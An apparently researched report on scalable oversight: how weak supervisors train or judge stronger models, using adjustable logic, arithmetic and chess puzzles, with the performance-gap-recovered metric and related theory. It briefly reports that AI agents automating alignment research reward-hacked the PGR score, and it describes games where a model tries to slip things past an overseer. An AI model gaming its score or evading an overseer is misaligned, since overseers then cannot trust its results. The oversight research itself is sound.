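# Reasoning puzzles with adjustable difficulty as tests of weak supervision over stronger models

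## The supervision problem and how a capability gap is measured

Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. The supervisor can provide answers for the stronger model to learn from, rewards for its attempts, or judgments of its finished work. Many experiments in this field use small artificial problems that a computer program can generate in any quantity, such as logic puzzles in which some speakers always lie, chess positions with one best move, and long chains of arithmetic. Because these problems have known answers and adjustable difficulty, experimenters can measure how far a supervisor lags behind the model it oversees and how the supervision changes as that gap grows.

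In this report, the supervisor is the weaker person, model or program, and the student is the stronger model that it trains or judges. The capability gap is the difference in their performance on a stated task. It is usually measured in percentage points of accuracy, and sometimes in rating points like those used in chess.

### Why nobody can run the experiment directly

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works when the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

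A direct test would have people supervise a model that outperforms them at most tasks and measure how well they do. No such model existed when *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed a research programme for the problem. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, but someone still has to score the result, and if the model is better than every available person, nobody has a trustworthy set of answers to score it against. In a LessWrong post, juan v concludes that studying supervision directly on the tasks people care about is infeasible by definition, because researchers would not know whether they had reached the goal.

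Experimenters therefore recreate the problem at a lower level of capability. They choose a task with known answers, assign a supervisor who doesn't know them, and withhold the answers from the supervisor until scoring.

### Sandwiching, with people and then with models

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, called this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and the benchmark is a model that expert engineers have trained. In another, the supervisors of a translation model speak one of the two languages and have only a dictionary for the other. (*Confirmation bias* (2025) credits Irving and Askell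 with an earlier form of the idea, in 2019.)

Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified version. Their non-experts could question an unreliable chat model as much as they liked but could get no help from experts, and the researchers used an existing answer key instead of experts for grading. Two groups of five hired participants each answered 100 multiple-choice questions, one group on specialised exam material and the other on short stories of about 5,000 words. The story group were competent readers, but they were weak supervisors because they had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants working with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by as much as 36 points.

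The study also shows that a supervisor's weakness should be measured for each person or model, because a supposed gap can easily turn out to be missing. One participant in each group scored far above the rest. On the exam questions this person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four; on the stories the figures were 89% and 49%. Both also outscored the model's best result, so the model was not stronger than these two supervisors, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

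Researchers still use the design with human supervisors. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) gives the supervising role to users who may lack software expertise, and an expert who takes no part in the work grades how well the final document matches what the user wanted. But human trials are slow, and Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. Their approach works with any pair of models and any task with a scoring rule, and researchers can test a new idea without recruiting participants. However, the analogy to human supervision is looser, because a small model's mistakes may differ from a person's.

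Puzzle experiments also depart from Cotra's advice. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks such as health advice, where no simple formula can define a good answer, and set aside Go because the win or loss at the end of each game is enough to train a superhuman player. A puzzle with an answer key is like Go in this respect, so researchers who use one for oversight experiments withhold the key while the student trains and use it only for scoring.

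### How a student learns from a supervisor

A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples from one task, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly for each question to make the supplied answer more probable. Answers supplied by a supervisor are called weak labels, and the student trains on the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

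Burns and colleagues use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a student outperforms the supervisor that labelled its training data. They hoped for this result because a strong pretrained model may already have the skill in question, in which case the weak labels only have to draw it out. A student that instead learned to predict its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would get exactly the supervisor's score.

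In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the student attempts each problem several times without an answer to copy. A program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like those with good marks more likely. Puzzle generators usually come with a marking program. To create weak supervision, an experimenter replaces that program with a judge that is sometimes wrong.

Judging an answer can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a puzzle has ten islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and each makes one statement about the others. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to assign the two types. A solver may have to search through many of them, while checking a proposed assignment takes only ten tests, one per statement. A supervisor too weak to solve the puzzle may therefore still be able to check an answer to it. But if a student reports only the final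 number of a long calculation, the surest check is to do the calculation again.

So the capability gap depends on what the supervisor is doing. If it writes labels, its accuracy at solving is the relevant figure; if it judges, what counts is its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, keep the two abilities apart. They pit models against each other in games where one side tries to get something past the other, and fit two Elo ratings to each model, one for its play as the overseer and one for its play as the opponent. Elo ratings turn a lead into an expected chance of winning:

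chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−lead/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of zero gives an even chance.

### Three scores and a ratio

Most experiments with weak labels follow a recipe from Burns and colleagues, which produces three scores on the same test problems.

1. The supervisor's score. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers and test it. They then have it label a fresh set of problems.
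2. The student's score. They fine-tune a large model on those weak labels.
3. The strong ceiling. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it can do with good supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student's score on the scale between the other two:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a supervisor solves 40% of a set of puzzles, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student trained on weak labels solves 56%. The student has gained 16 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the PGR is 16/40 = 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

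Values outside that range occur. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used the small model GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The supervisor scored 64.9%. A student trained with an extra term to reinforce its own confident predictions scored 62.2%, below its supervisor, for a PGR of about −0.11. If the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling, the ratio is meaningless, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) prints a dash in such cases.

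The ceiling is the result of a training run, so it depends on the training method. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses the same ratio for reasoning tasks, but its ceiling is the student's performance after reinforcement learning. In the invented example, if reinforcement learning took the strong model to 90% instead of 80%, the same student, still at 56%, would have a PGR of 16/50, or 0.32, instead of 0.40.

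The performance gap recovered (PGR) also does not measure how accurate the student is. Lang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter student with two different supervisors on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The student reached 77.9% accuracy with GPT-2 as supervisor and 88.1% with a larger Qwen model. The PGRs were nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.45, even though the student made almost twice as many mistakes when GPT-2 supervised it.

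### What noise does to the ratio

PGR divides by the distance between supervisor and ceiling, so a small distance magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose the supervisor scores 77%, the student 78%, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is one third. If the student scored one point higher, the PGR would double to two thirds, and if the supervisor scored one point higher instead, it would drop to zero. In the earlier example, with 40 points between supervisor and ceiling, one extra point for the student adds only 0.025.

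Published results show the same effect at gaps of ordinary size. Lang and colleagues tried a different training loss (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) with both of their SciQ supervisors. With GPT-2, where the gap was 28.7 points, the new loss raised accuracy by 0.6 points and PGR by 0.02. With the stronger supervisor, where the gap was 9.6 points, it raised accuracy by 0.5 points and PGR by 0.05. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, so the uncertainty in PGR is nearly five times as large.

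Puzzle generators can reduce sampling error by supplying more test problems. At 80% accuracy, a test of 1,600 problems gives a standard error of one percentage point. With a 3-point gap, reducing the student's share of the error in performance gap recovered (PGR) to 0.05 would take about 71,000 problems. A program can generate that many, but a collection of exam questions generally cannot supply them. Extra test problems do not reduce the variation between training runs.

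*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead of PGR, after finding that differences in PGR between supervisors gave no meaningful insight. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a measure that needs no ceiling: the error of a strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels, divided by the error of the student trained on weak labels. A value above 1 means that training on the weak labels gave the lower error. This comparison would matter to a developer with few correct labels.

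PGR is still the usual measure, and AI agents have now been used to search for methods that raise it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two people spent seven days improving existing methods for a 4-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor, and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic's technical report also describes reward hacking, in which the agents raised the score in ways the researchers had not intended. Trying many methods and keeping the one with the highest PGR also favours lucky runs, so it makes sense to check the result on a fresh set of problems.

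### Two ways to vary the gap

One way to test how supervision fares as the capability gap grows is to hold the problems fixed and change the models. Burns and colleagues did this with a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The other way is to hold the two models fixed and change the problems, for example by adding islanders to the puzzle. Adjustable puzzles make this easy, since it needs only two models and a puzzle generator. The results of the two methods may not follow the same curve, because changing the problems moves both the supervisor's score and the ceiling. The invented figures below illustrate this difference.

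| Islanders in the puzzle | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Gap in points | Wrong weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 3 | 5% |
| 6 | 70% | 92% | 22 | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 10% | 35% | 25 | 90% |
| 25 | 1% | 4% | 3 | 99% |

As the puzzles grow, the gap widens and then narrows, because both models eventually fail. The gap is 3 points with either three or twenty-five islanders, but the student's training labels are almost all correct with three and almost all wrong with twenty-five. With ten islanders and a fixed student, the gap instead widens steadily as the supervisor gets weaker. A supervisor that solves 58% of those puzzles is 22 points below the ceiling, the same gap as in the six-islander row, but 42% of its labels are wrong instead of 30%. A plot of PGR against the gap would put these two experiments at the same horizontal position, though there is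 no reason to expect their PGR to be equal.

Engels and colleagues propose a simple model to explain why gaps behave this way. Skill at a task stays flat until a language model reaches some minimum general ability, then rises in a straight line, then goes flat again when no further gain is possible. They tested the idea on a counting game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs stopped improving once the models found the winning strategy. The researchers measured general ability by the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, an imperfect stand-in, and some of the less able models strayed from the fitted line. If the pattern holds, two models a fixed distance apart in general ability can be level on one task and far apart on another. Making a puzzle harder shifts the flat stretches,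 so the same two models fall on a different part of the line.

Even when the problems stay the same, PGR depends on which model changes. On standard language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that widening the gap with a larger student raised PGR, while widening it with a smaller supervisor lowered it. On chess puzzles, a larger student also lowered PGR. Researchers who report that supervision gets worse as the gap grows should therefore state what they varied, and every PGR should appear with the three scores used to calculate it.

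### Other ways to place the supervisor

A weak supervisor can be a capable person working under a handicap instead of a smaller model. Bowman and colleagues gave capable readers a time limit, and a commenter on Cotra's post suggested withholding relevant facts from people who could otherwise do the task. Experimenters can also help a supervisor that is too weak to be useful on its own. An answer key lets even a very weak model mark final answers, though it does not help the model judge the reasoning behind them. Hints let an experimenter vary the amount of help, for example by revealing the types of two islanders out of ten, then four, and measuring the supervisor's accuracy each time. A solver, a conventional program that works out the puzzle by search or logic, gives the supervisor perfect skill at one kind of problem but does not help with any other. More computing time lets the supervisor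 make many attempts and take the most common answer, which helps only when its mistakes do not all lead to the same wrong answer.

An experimenter can also withhold supervision on the hard problems entirely. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studies students that must do well on hard tasks for which human supervision may be unavailable. In weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, supervision exists on the hard tasks but may be unreliable.

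Experimenters can control a supervisor's accuracy most exactly by starting with correct judgments and reversing a chosen share of them. Reversing 30%, for example, yields a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. But when a small model is right 70% of the time, its mistakes depend on the problem rather than occurring at random. They may be concentrated on hard problems or follow a shortcut that the student can learn. Burns and colleagues found in early tests that students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were difficult to imitate. Two supervisors with the same accuracy, and so the same measured gap, can therefore produce quite different students.

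## How puzzle difficulty is set, and whether the setting measures what it should

An experimenter who needs a supervisor that is right about 70% of the time can usually get one by making the puzzles larger or smaller. To do this, the experimenter changes the difficulty setting, a number given to the puzzle-writing program, such as how many islanders or calculation steps a puzzle has. The setting describes only the puzzle, so the experimenter has to test both models to learn how the capability gap between them changes with it.

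### Generators and checkers

A procedural generator is a program that writes new problems from a few parameters and a random seed. *RLVE* (2025) defines each task as a text template, a generator that fills it in, and a verifier that scores the answer. The generator takes an integer difficulty level, starting at zero. In a sorting task, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Each task has its own rule for turning the level into a problem, so level 5 in sorting and level 5 in a logic puzzle may not be equally hard.

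*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library that pairs more than 100 generators with checkers. In one task, Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 4 and 6 and a target of 94, one solution is 25 × 4 − 6. The generator picks the numbers and writes the question. When a model replies, the checker tests whether its expression equals the target, so it can accept any correct solution. For a puzzle with a single solution, the checker only has to compare the reply with the stored answer.

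The library has three groups of parameters. Difficulty parameters control quantities such as the number of points in a graph or letters in a word. Structural parameters control the form of the problem, such as the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters change names and number formats, and should not affect difficulty. An experimenter can use them to test the supervisor. If renaming the islanders changes its accuracy, its mistakes depend on the wording as well as the logic.

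### Four families of puzzles

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, give an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would have to be a knave. Both halves of his "if and only if" statement would then be false, which would make the whole statement true, and a knave cannot say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight. His statement is then true, as a knight's must be.

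Xie and colleagues vary the number of people in each puzzle from two to eight and combine one to four Boolean operators, which are connecting words such as "and", "or" and "if and only if". Going from two people to eight raises the number of possible answers from 4 to 256, which lowers the chance that a random guess is right from 25% to 0.4%. Extra operators don't change the number of possible answers, but they make each statement harder to evaluate.

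In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues about a row of houses to work out who or what belongs in each. Suppose three houses are coloured red, green and blue, and a cat, a dog and a zebra live in them, one in each. The clues are that the green house is immediately to the left of the red one, the dog lives in the blue house, and the zebra lives in the first house. The first clue puts the blue house at one end. It cannot be the first house, because the dog and the zebra would then share it. The order is therefore green, red, blue, and the animals are the zebra, the cat and the dog.

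There are 36 ways to fill in this small puzzle. A third attribute, such as each owner's drink, raises the number to 216, and five houses with five attributes allow about 25 billion. But grid size is an incomplete measure of difficulty, because two puzzles with the same grid can need very different amounts of work depending on their clues. A clue that directly names a house removes many possibilities at once, while a clue about neighbours may be useless until the solver has worked out something else.

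Multi-step arithmetic needs no search. In a short problem, the solver might start with 7, add 5, double the result and subtract 9, getting running totals of 12, 24 and 15. A generator can make the problem harder by adding steps, which creates more chances to make a mistake, or by using larger numbers, which makes each step less reliable.

Chess puzzles usually come from a collection rather than a generator. In an easy one, White moves a rook from a1 to a8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns on f7, g7 and h7 block the king's escape from g8 and no black piece can defend. The website Lichess gives each puzzle a rating, much as it rates players. A puzzle's rating falls when someone solves it and rises when someone fails.

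Those ratings measure how hard the puzzles are for people, and they may put the puzzles in the wrong order for a language model. Each Lichess puzzle has a sequence of best moves, but Burns and colleagues asked their models only for the first, so a puzzle with an obvious first capture and a hard third move could have a high human rating and still be easy under this scoring. People may also overlook a quiet move that a model finds as easily as a check. Researchers can test for misordering by grouping puzzles by rating and checking whether each model's accuracy falls as the ratings rise. The order matters most when they train a student only on easy puzzles and test it on hard ones, because the ratings then determine which puzzles are in each set.

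### From errors per step to a capability gap

Arithmetic chains are simple enough that we can calculate how the accuracy gap between student and supervisor should change with difficulty. Suppose the student gets each step right 99% of the time and the supervisor 95% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. With *n* steps, the student's accuracy is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> and the supervisor's is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

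| Steps | Student | Supervisor | Gap in points | Student ÷ supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 31 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 36 | 62 |

(The gaps and ratios use unrounded accuracies.)

The gap in points grows and then shrinks, while the ratio keeps growing. If *s* is the student's step accuracy and *w* the supervisor's, the gap in points is largest at

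*n* = ln(ln *w* / ln *s*) / ln(*s* / *w*)

which is 39.5 steps in this case. Someone who measured the gap in points would conclude that the two models become more alike between 40 and 100 steps. Someone who measured the ratio would conclude that they become less alike. Both are correct, which is why a capability gap needs a stated unit.

The accuracy gap between supervisor and student is widest on 40-step problems, but these are a poor source of weak labels because the supervisor gets 87% of them wrong. On seven-step problems, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student 93%, a gap of 23 points. Beyond 13 steps, more than half of the supervisor's labels are wrong.

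Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the supervisor's 95% is an average, with a step accuracy of 99% on half of the problems and 91% on the other half. It would then solve 35% of 40-step problems instead of 13%, because its errors would fall mostly on problems it would have got wrong anyway. The gap would be 32 points instead of 54. At 100 steps, the supervisor would still solve 18%, almost all from the half it handles well. When errors cluster like this, the supervisor solves more long problems than the simple formula predicts, and its labels are fairly good on one group of problems.

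If a model catches and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes, its step accuracy rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. A supervisor that fixes four mistakes in five goes from 95% to 99%, the same as a student that never checks its work. If the student also fixes four in five, it reaches 99.8%, and the gap between them peaks at about 200 steps instead of 40. So reasoning models that reread their work may need far longer problems to produce the same gap.

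Step accuracy can also fall as a solution gets longer. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 multiplications in a single prompt, each a three-digit number times a two-digit number. No answer depended on an earlier one, but accuracy still fell below 5% on the last problems. Part of that drop may come from problems the model never reached, because Cao and Xie counted unanswered problems as wrong.

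They then cut the model's working every 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and let it continue with only the original question and the last 256 tokens. Overall accuracy rose from 47% to 74%. In this model, then, long contexts (the text the model has in front of it) caused many of the errors, and the chance of an error was not the same at step 50 as at step 5. If a supervisor starts to lose accuracy at a shorter context length than its student does, a longer problem widens the gap between them by more than we would expect from their accuracies on short problems.

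### Whether accuracy falls as the setting rises

Xie and colleagues tested ten models on Knights and Knaves in early 2025. Four of them appear below, next to the chance of guessing correctly.

| Solver | 2 people | 4 people | 6 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 99% | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 77% | 75% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 49% | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 34% | 9% | 1% |
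| Random guess | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |

Most of the models were less accurate on puzzles with more people. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, scoring 73% with three people and 88% with seven. The number of people is therefore a good difficulty setting for GPT-4o but a poor one for DeepSeek-R1.

The gap also depends on the pair of models. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it is 5 points with two people, about 15 with three to five, and 10 with eight, so it rises and then falls, as in the arithmetic example. With GPT-4o as the supervisor and DeepSeek-R1 as the student, it grows from 23 points with two people to 72 with eight.

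Training can change how accurate a model is at a given difficulty setting. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%. An experimenter who had chosen eight people because the model failed at that size would have to choose a new size after training.

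Stojanovski and colleagues compared easy and hard settings across their library. On the hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 71.9% on code tasks and 25.6% on algorithm tasks. In geometry, it fell by 33.1% for o3-mini but only 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Moving from easy to hard therefore doesn't add the same amount of difficulty across tasks, or even across models on one task. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the drops reveal shallow skills, with models applying solution templates instead of reasoning robustly. But accuracy can also drop steeply just because problems get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 90% of 10-step problems and 37% of 100-step problems.

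Newer puzzle families also get harder as the level rises, though the evidence for the upper levels is weak. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new families, each with its own generator and checker, starting from 400 existing ones. They tested two models at levels 5, 7 and 10. Single-attempt accuracy fell steadily as the level rose, on both old and new families. Between levels 7 and 10, Doubao-1.6-Thinking fell from 58% to 51% on the old families and from 67% to 49% on the new ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 60% to 57% on the old families and from 69% to 57% on the new ones. The scores are consistent with about 55 problems per level, which would give each score a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

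When Liu and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, scores on the old families rose slightly from level 7 to level 10, from 64% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 78% to 79% for Doubao. These changes are also within the noise, but they show that a higher level can make a model less reliable without adding many problems that it fails on all eight attempts.

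The number of attempts can greatly change the measured gap. *Sequential Beats Joint* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on three Reasoning Gym tasks.

| Task | Gap on one attempt | Gap when any of 32 attempts counts |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 56 points | 89 points |
| Zebra puzzles | 61 points | 39 points |
| Countdown | 58 points | 62 points |

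The three gaps are nearly equal with one attempt, but with 32 attempts the gap on Knights and Knaves is more than twice the gap on zebra puzzles. The small model solved 4% of zebra puzzles on a single attempt, but found the answer to 61% at least once in 32 attempts.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model gets a correct answer by chance. Thirty-two random guesses at a three-person Knights and Knaves puzzle have a 99% chance of including the right answer, compared with 12% for an eight-person puzzle. Single-attempt accuracy is the relevant measure for a supervisor that writes one label per problem. Results over many attempts are more useful for checking whether a student ever produces a correct answer that a reward could reinforce.

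Some settings make problems harder only up to a point. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) built a generator of logical constraints and used a solver to ensure that each could be satisfied. Each constraint consists of clauses that each require at least one of several conditions to hold. The difficulty setting is the number of clauses per variable, which they varied from 0.5 to 5. When the variables were Boolean (true or false), the task was hardest at a ratio of about 2. With few clauses, the constraint allowed almost any output, so it made little difference. With many clauses, so few outputs remained that the right one was easy to predict.

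This result comes from a plain neural network that learned to predict outputs from examples and was not given the constraint. A language model that reads a puzzle and reasons about it may behave differently, but the same mechanism could apply to zebra puzzles, where extra clues make the text longer but leave fewer arrangements to consider.

Buleshnyi and colleagues also found that they could raise difficulty consistently by dividing the inputs into more regions with different constraints, which lowered accuracy. In one configuration, the network reached 91% accuracy when they discarded examples that broke the constraint, but 71% when they changed the outputs of those examples to satisfy it, because the changed outputs were more varied. A change elsewhere in the generator can therefore alter the effect of a difficulty setting.

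### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) drew a much broader conclusion from puzzles of increasing size in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured checkers must change places. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left together. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

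Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 samples per model for each puzzle and size, using a simulator to check the moves. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that did not write out long reasoning. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

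*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a short reply, most of it written by the AI model Claude Opus. Its clearest objection concerns River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked every model wrong on them, but failing an impossible puzzle is not evidence about reasoning. In an oversight experiment, the same mistake would give the supervisor and the student equal scores and hide the capability gap between them.

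Lawsen also argues that the models failed on Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the token limit allows. But most of the models collapsed before nine disks, which takes 511 moves and about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit. The evidence is an output posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This output shows that early stopping happens, but not how many of the failures it explains.

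In another test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it correctly shows that a model can state the method, but not that it could carry out 32,767 moves without error. Shojaee and colleagues report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help them. These results suggest that the models had more trouble carrying out the method than finding it.

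Occasional mistakes could also look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and under 1% of nine-disk puzzles. The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so accuracy drops sharply as disks are added, even with a constant error rate per move. Lawsen gives the same kind of calculation for tokens, but warns that it assumes a model cannot notice a problem and adapt. A constant error rate also does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles approached the point of collapse.

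The four puzzles do not share a scale of difficulty either. Going from seven disks to eight adds 128 moves to Tower of Hanoi, while going from seven checkers of each colour to eight adds 17 to Checker Jumping. The number of moves is also not a good measure of how hard each move is to choose. A simple rule gives the next move in Tower of Hanoi, but Blocks World has many possible moves, and finding its shortest solution is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. The instructions asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder problem than it was scored on.

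The models on both sides of the dispute date from 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed can't be taken as limits on the frontier systems of 2026. The 2026 scores from Li and colleagues and from Cao and Xie come from small open models, so they don't establish those limits either. A researcher who wants to use a current frontier model as the student would have to measure its accuracy at each puzzle size.

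### When the answer key is wrong

Lawsen recommends checking that a puzzle has a solution before scoring anyone on it. The Knights and Knaves generator used by Xie and colleagues guarantees exactly one solution. The check is harder when AI agents write the rules as well as the puzzles, as in Liu and colleagues' system. There, several solver programs must agree on the answer. Five other agents then see only the text of a puzzle and try to solve it by writing code, and the puzzle family passes if at least three get the agreed answer.

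Liu and colleagues then had people audit 100 of the families that one of the agent models had written, and found 85 usable. Eight of the other 15 had errors that could not be found by checking whether the solver programs agreed. In five of these, the programs all followed rules that differed from those in the text. One puzzle described swaps in both directions, while the code allowed swaps in only one. In the other three, all the programs used the same faulty method.

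A puzzle with a wrong answer key looks like a hard puzzle in the results, because a student that solves it as written gets no credit. This lowers the strong ceiling and so distorts the performance gap recovered. If the keys were wrong for every puzzle in 15 of 100 equally sized families, a perfect solver would score 85%, and training on correct reasoning could not raise that score.

Stricter filtering would remove more of these errors, but it would also remove difficult puzzles. The system accepted 55 of 100 sampled attempts to create a family, and Liu and colleagues note that the rejected ones tended to be harder. The reviewing agents can pass only what they can solve, so the hardest families are the least likely to be accepted, even though an experimenter would need them to challenge a very strong student.

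## What theory predicts as the gap grows

Theorists have modelled the capability gap in two ways. Most model training, in which a student learns from weak labels, and calculate what share of the supervisor's error the student picks up. In these models, a more capable student can be an advantage because it may know enough to disregard some of the wrong labels. The rating model of Engels and colleagues instead describes a contest in which the student tries to get something past the supervisor, and a more capable student is never easier to supervise.

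### Random errors and predictable ones

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions about puzzles correctly 70% of the time. If its errors are random, about 70% of the labels are correct in any group of questions that share an answer and look alike to the student. A student that adopts the group's majority label will usually be right. With nine labels, the majority is correct 90% of the time, and with 25 labels, 98%.

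Now suppose the supervisor mislabels exactly the 30% of puzzles that contain an "if and only if" statement. Its accuracy is still 70%, but its errors now follow a consistent pattern. A student that can recognise these statements fits the labels best by making the same mistake, and extra labels only reinforce it.

Averaging also stops working if the supervisor is too weak. On yes-or-no questions, a supervisor that is right less than half the time produces a wrong majority, and more labels then make the student worse. On puzzles with many possible answers, averaging can work even when the supervisor is usually wrong. If a supervisor solves 40% of ten-person Knights and Knaves puzzles and its mistakes scatter over the other 1,023 assignments, the right answer is still the most likely label for any given puzzle. But if its mistakes are mostly the same wrong answer, that answer can become the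 most likely label.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a real supervisor model gets certain examples wrong, with no separate process adding noise to its labels. Its errors can still look random to a student that does not use the features behind them. In an example from *Discrepancies are Virtue*, a supervisor identifies a car's make in a photograph by the car's design, so its mistakes depend on the design. Those mistakes are almost pure noise to a student that looks at the logo. The error they cause in the student shrinks in proportion to *d*/*N*, where *N* is the number of weak labels and *d* is roughly the number of features the student needs for the task.

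### Disagreement as a measure of gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. They use squared error, so the result applies to tasks with numerical answers:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the supervisor's answers and those of the student after training.

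For example, suppose the task is to predict how many steps a puzzle takes to solve, and two 10-step puzzles differ only in the islanders' names. The supervisor is misled by the names and predicts 13 and 9, for a mean squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The student ignores names, so it must give both puzzles the same number, and 11 fits the supervisor's labels best. The student's error is 1 and the misfit is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, which agrees with the formula, since 5 − 4 = 1. If the supervisor had predicted 12 for both puzzles, the student could have matched it with zero misfit, and both would have had an error of 4.

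In the proof, each complete set of answers is a point in space, and the squared error between two sets is the squared distance between their points. Training moves the student to the point closest to the supervisor's among those it can reach. The proof assumes that the student can also reach the correct answers, and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the correct answers then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The set is convex when training adjusts only a model's final linear layer, but it may not be when training adjusts all the layers.

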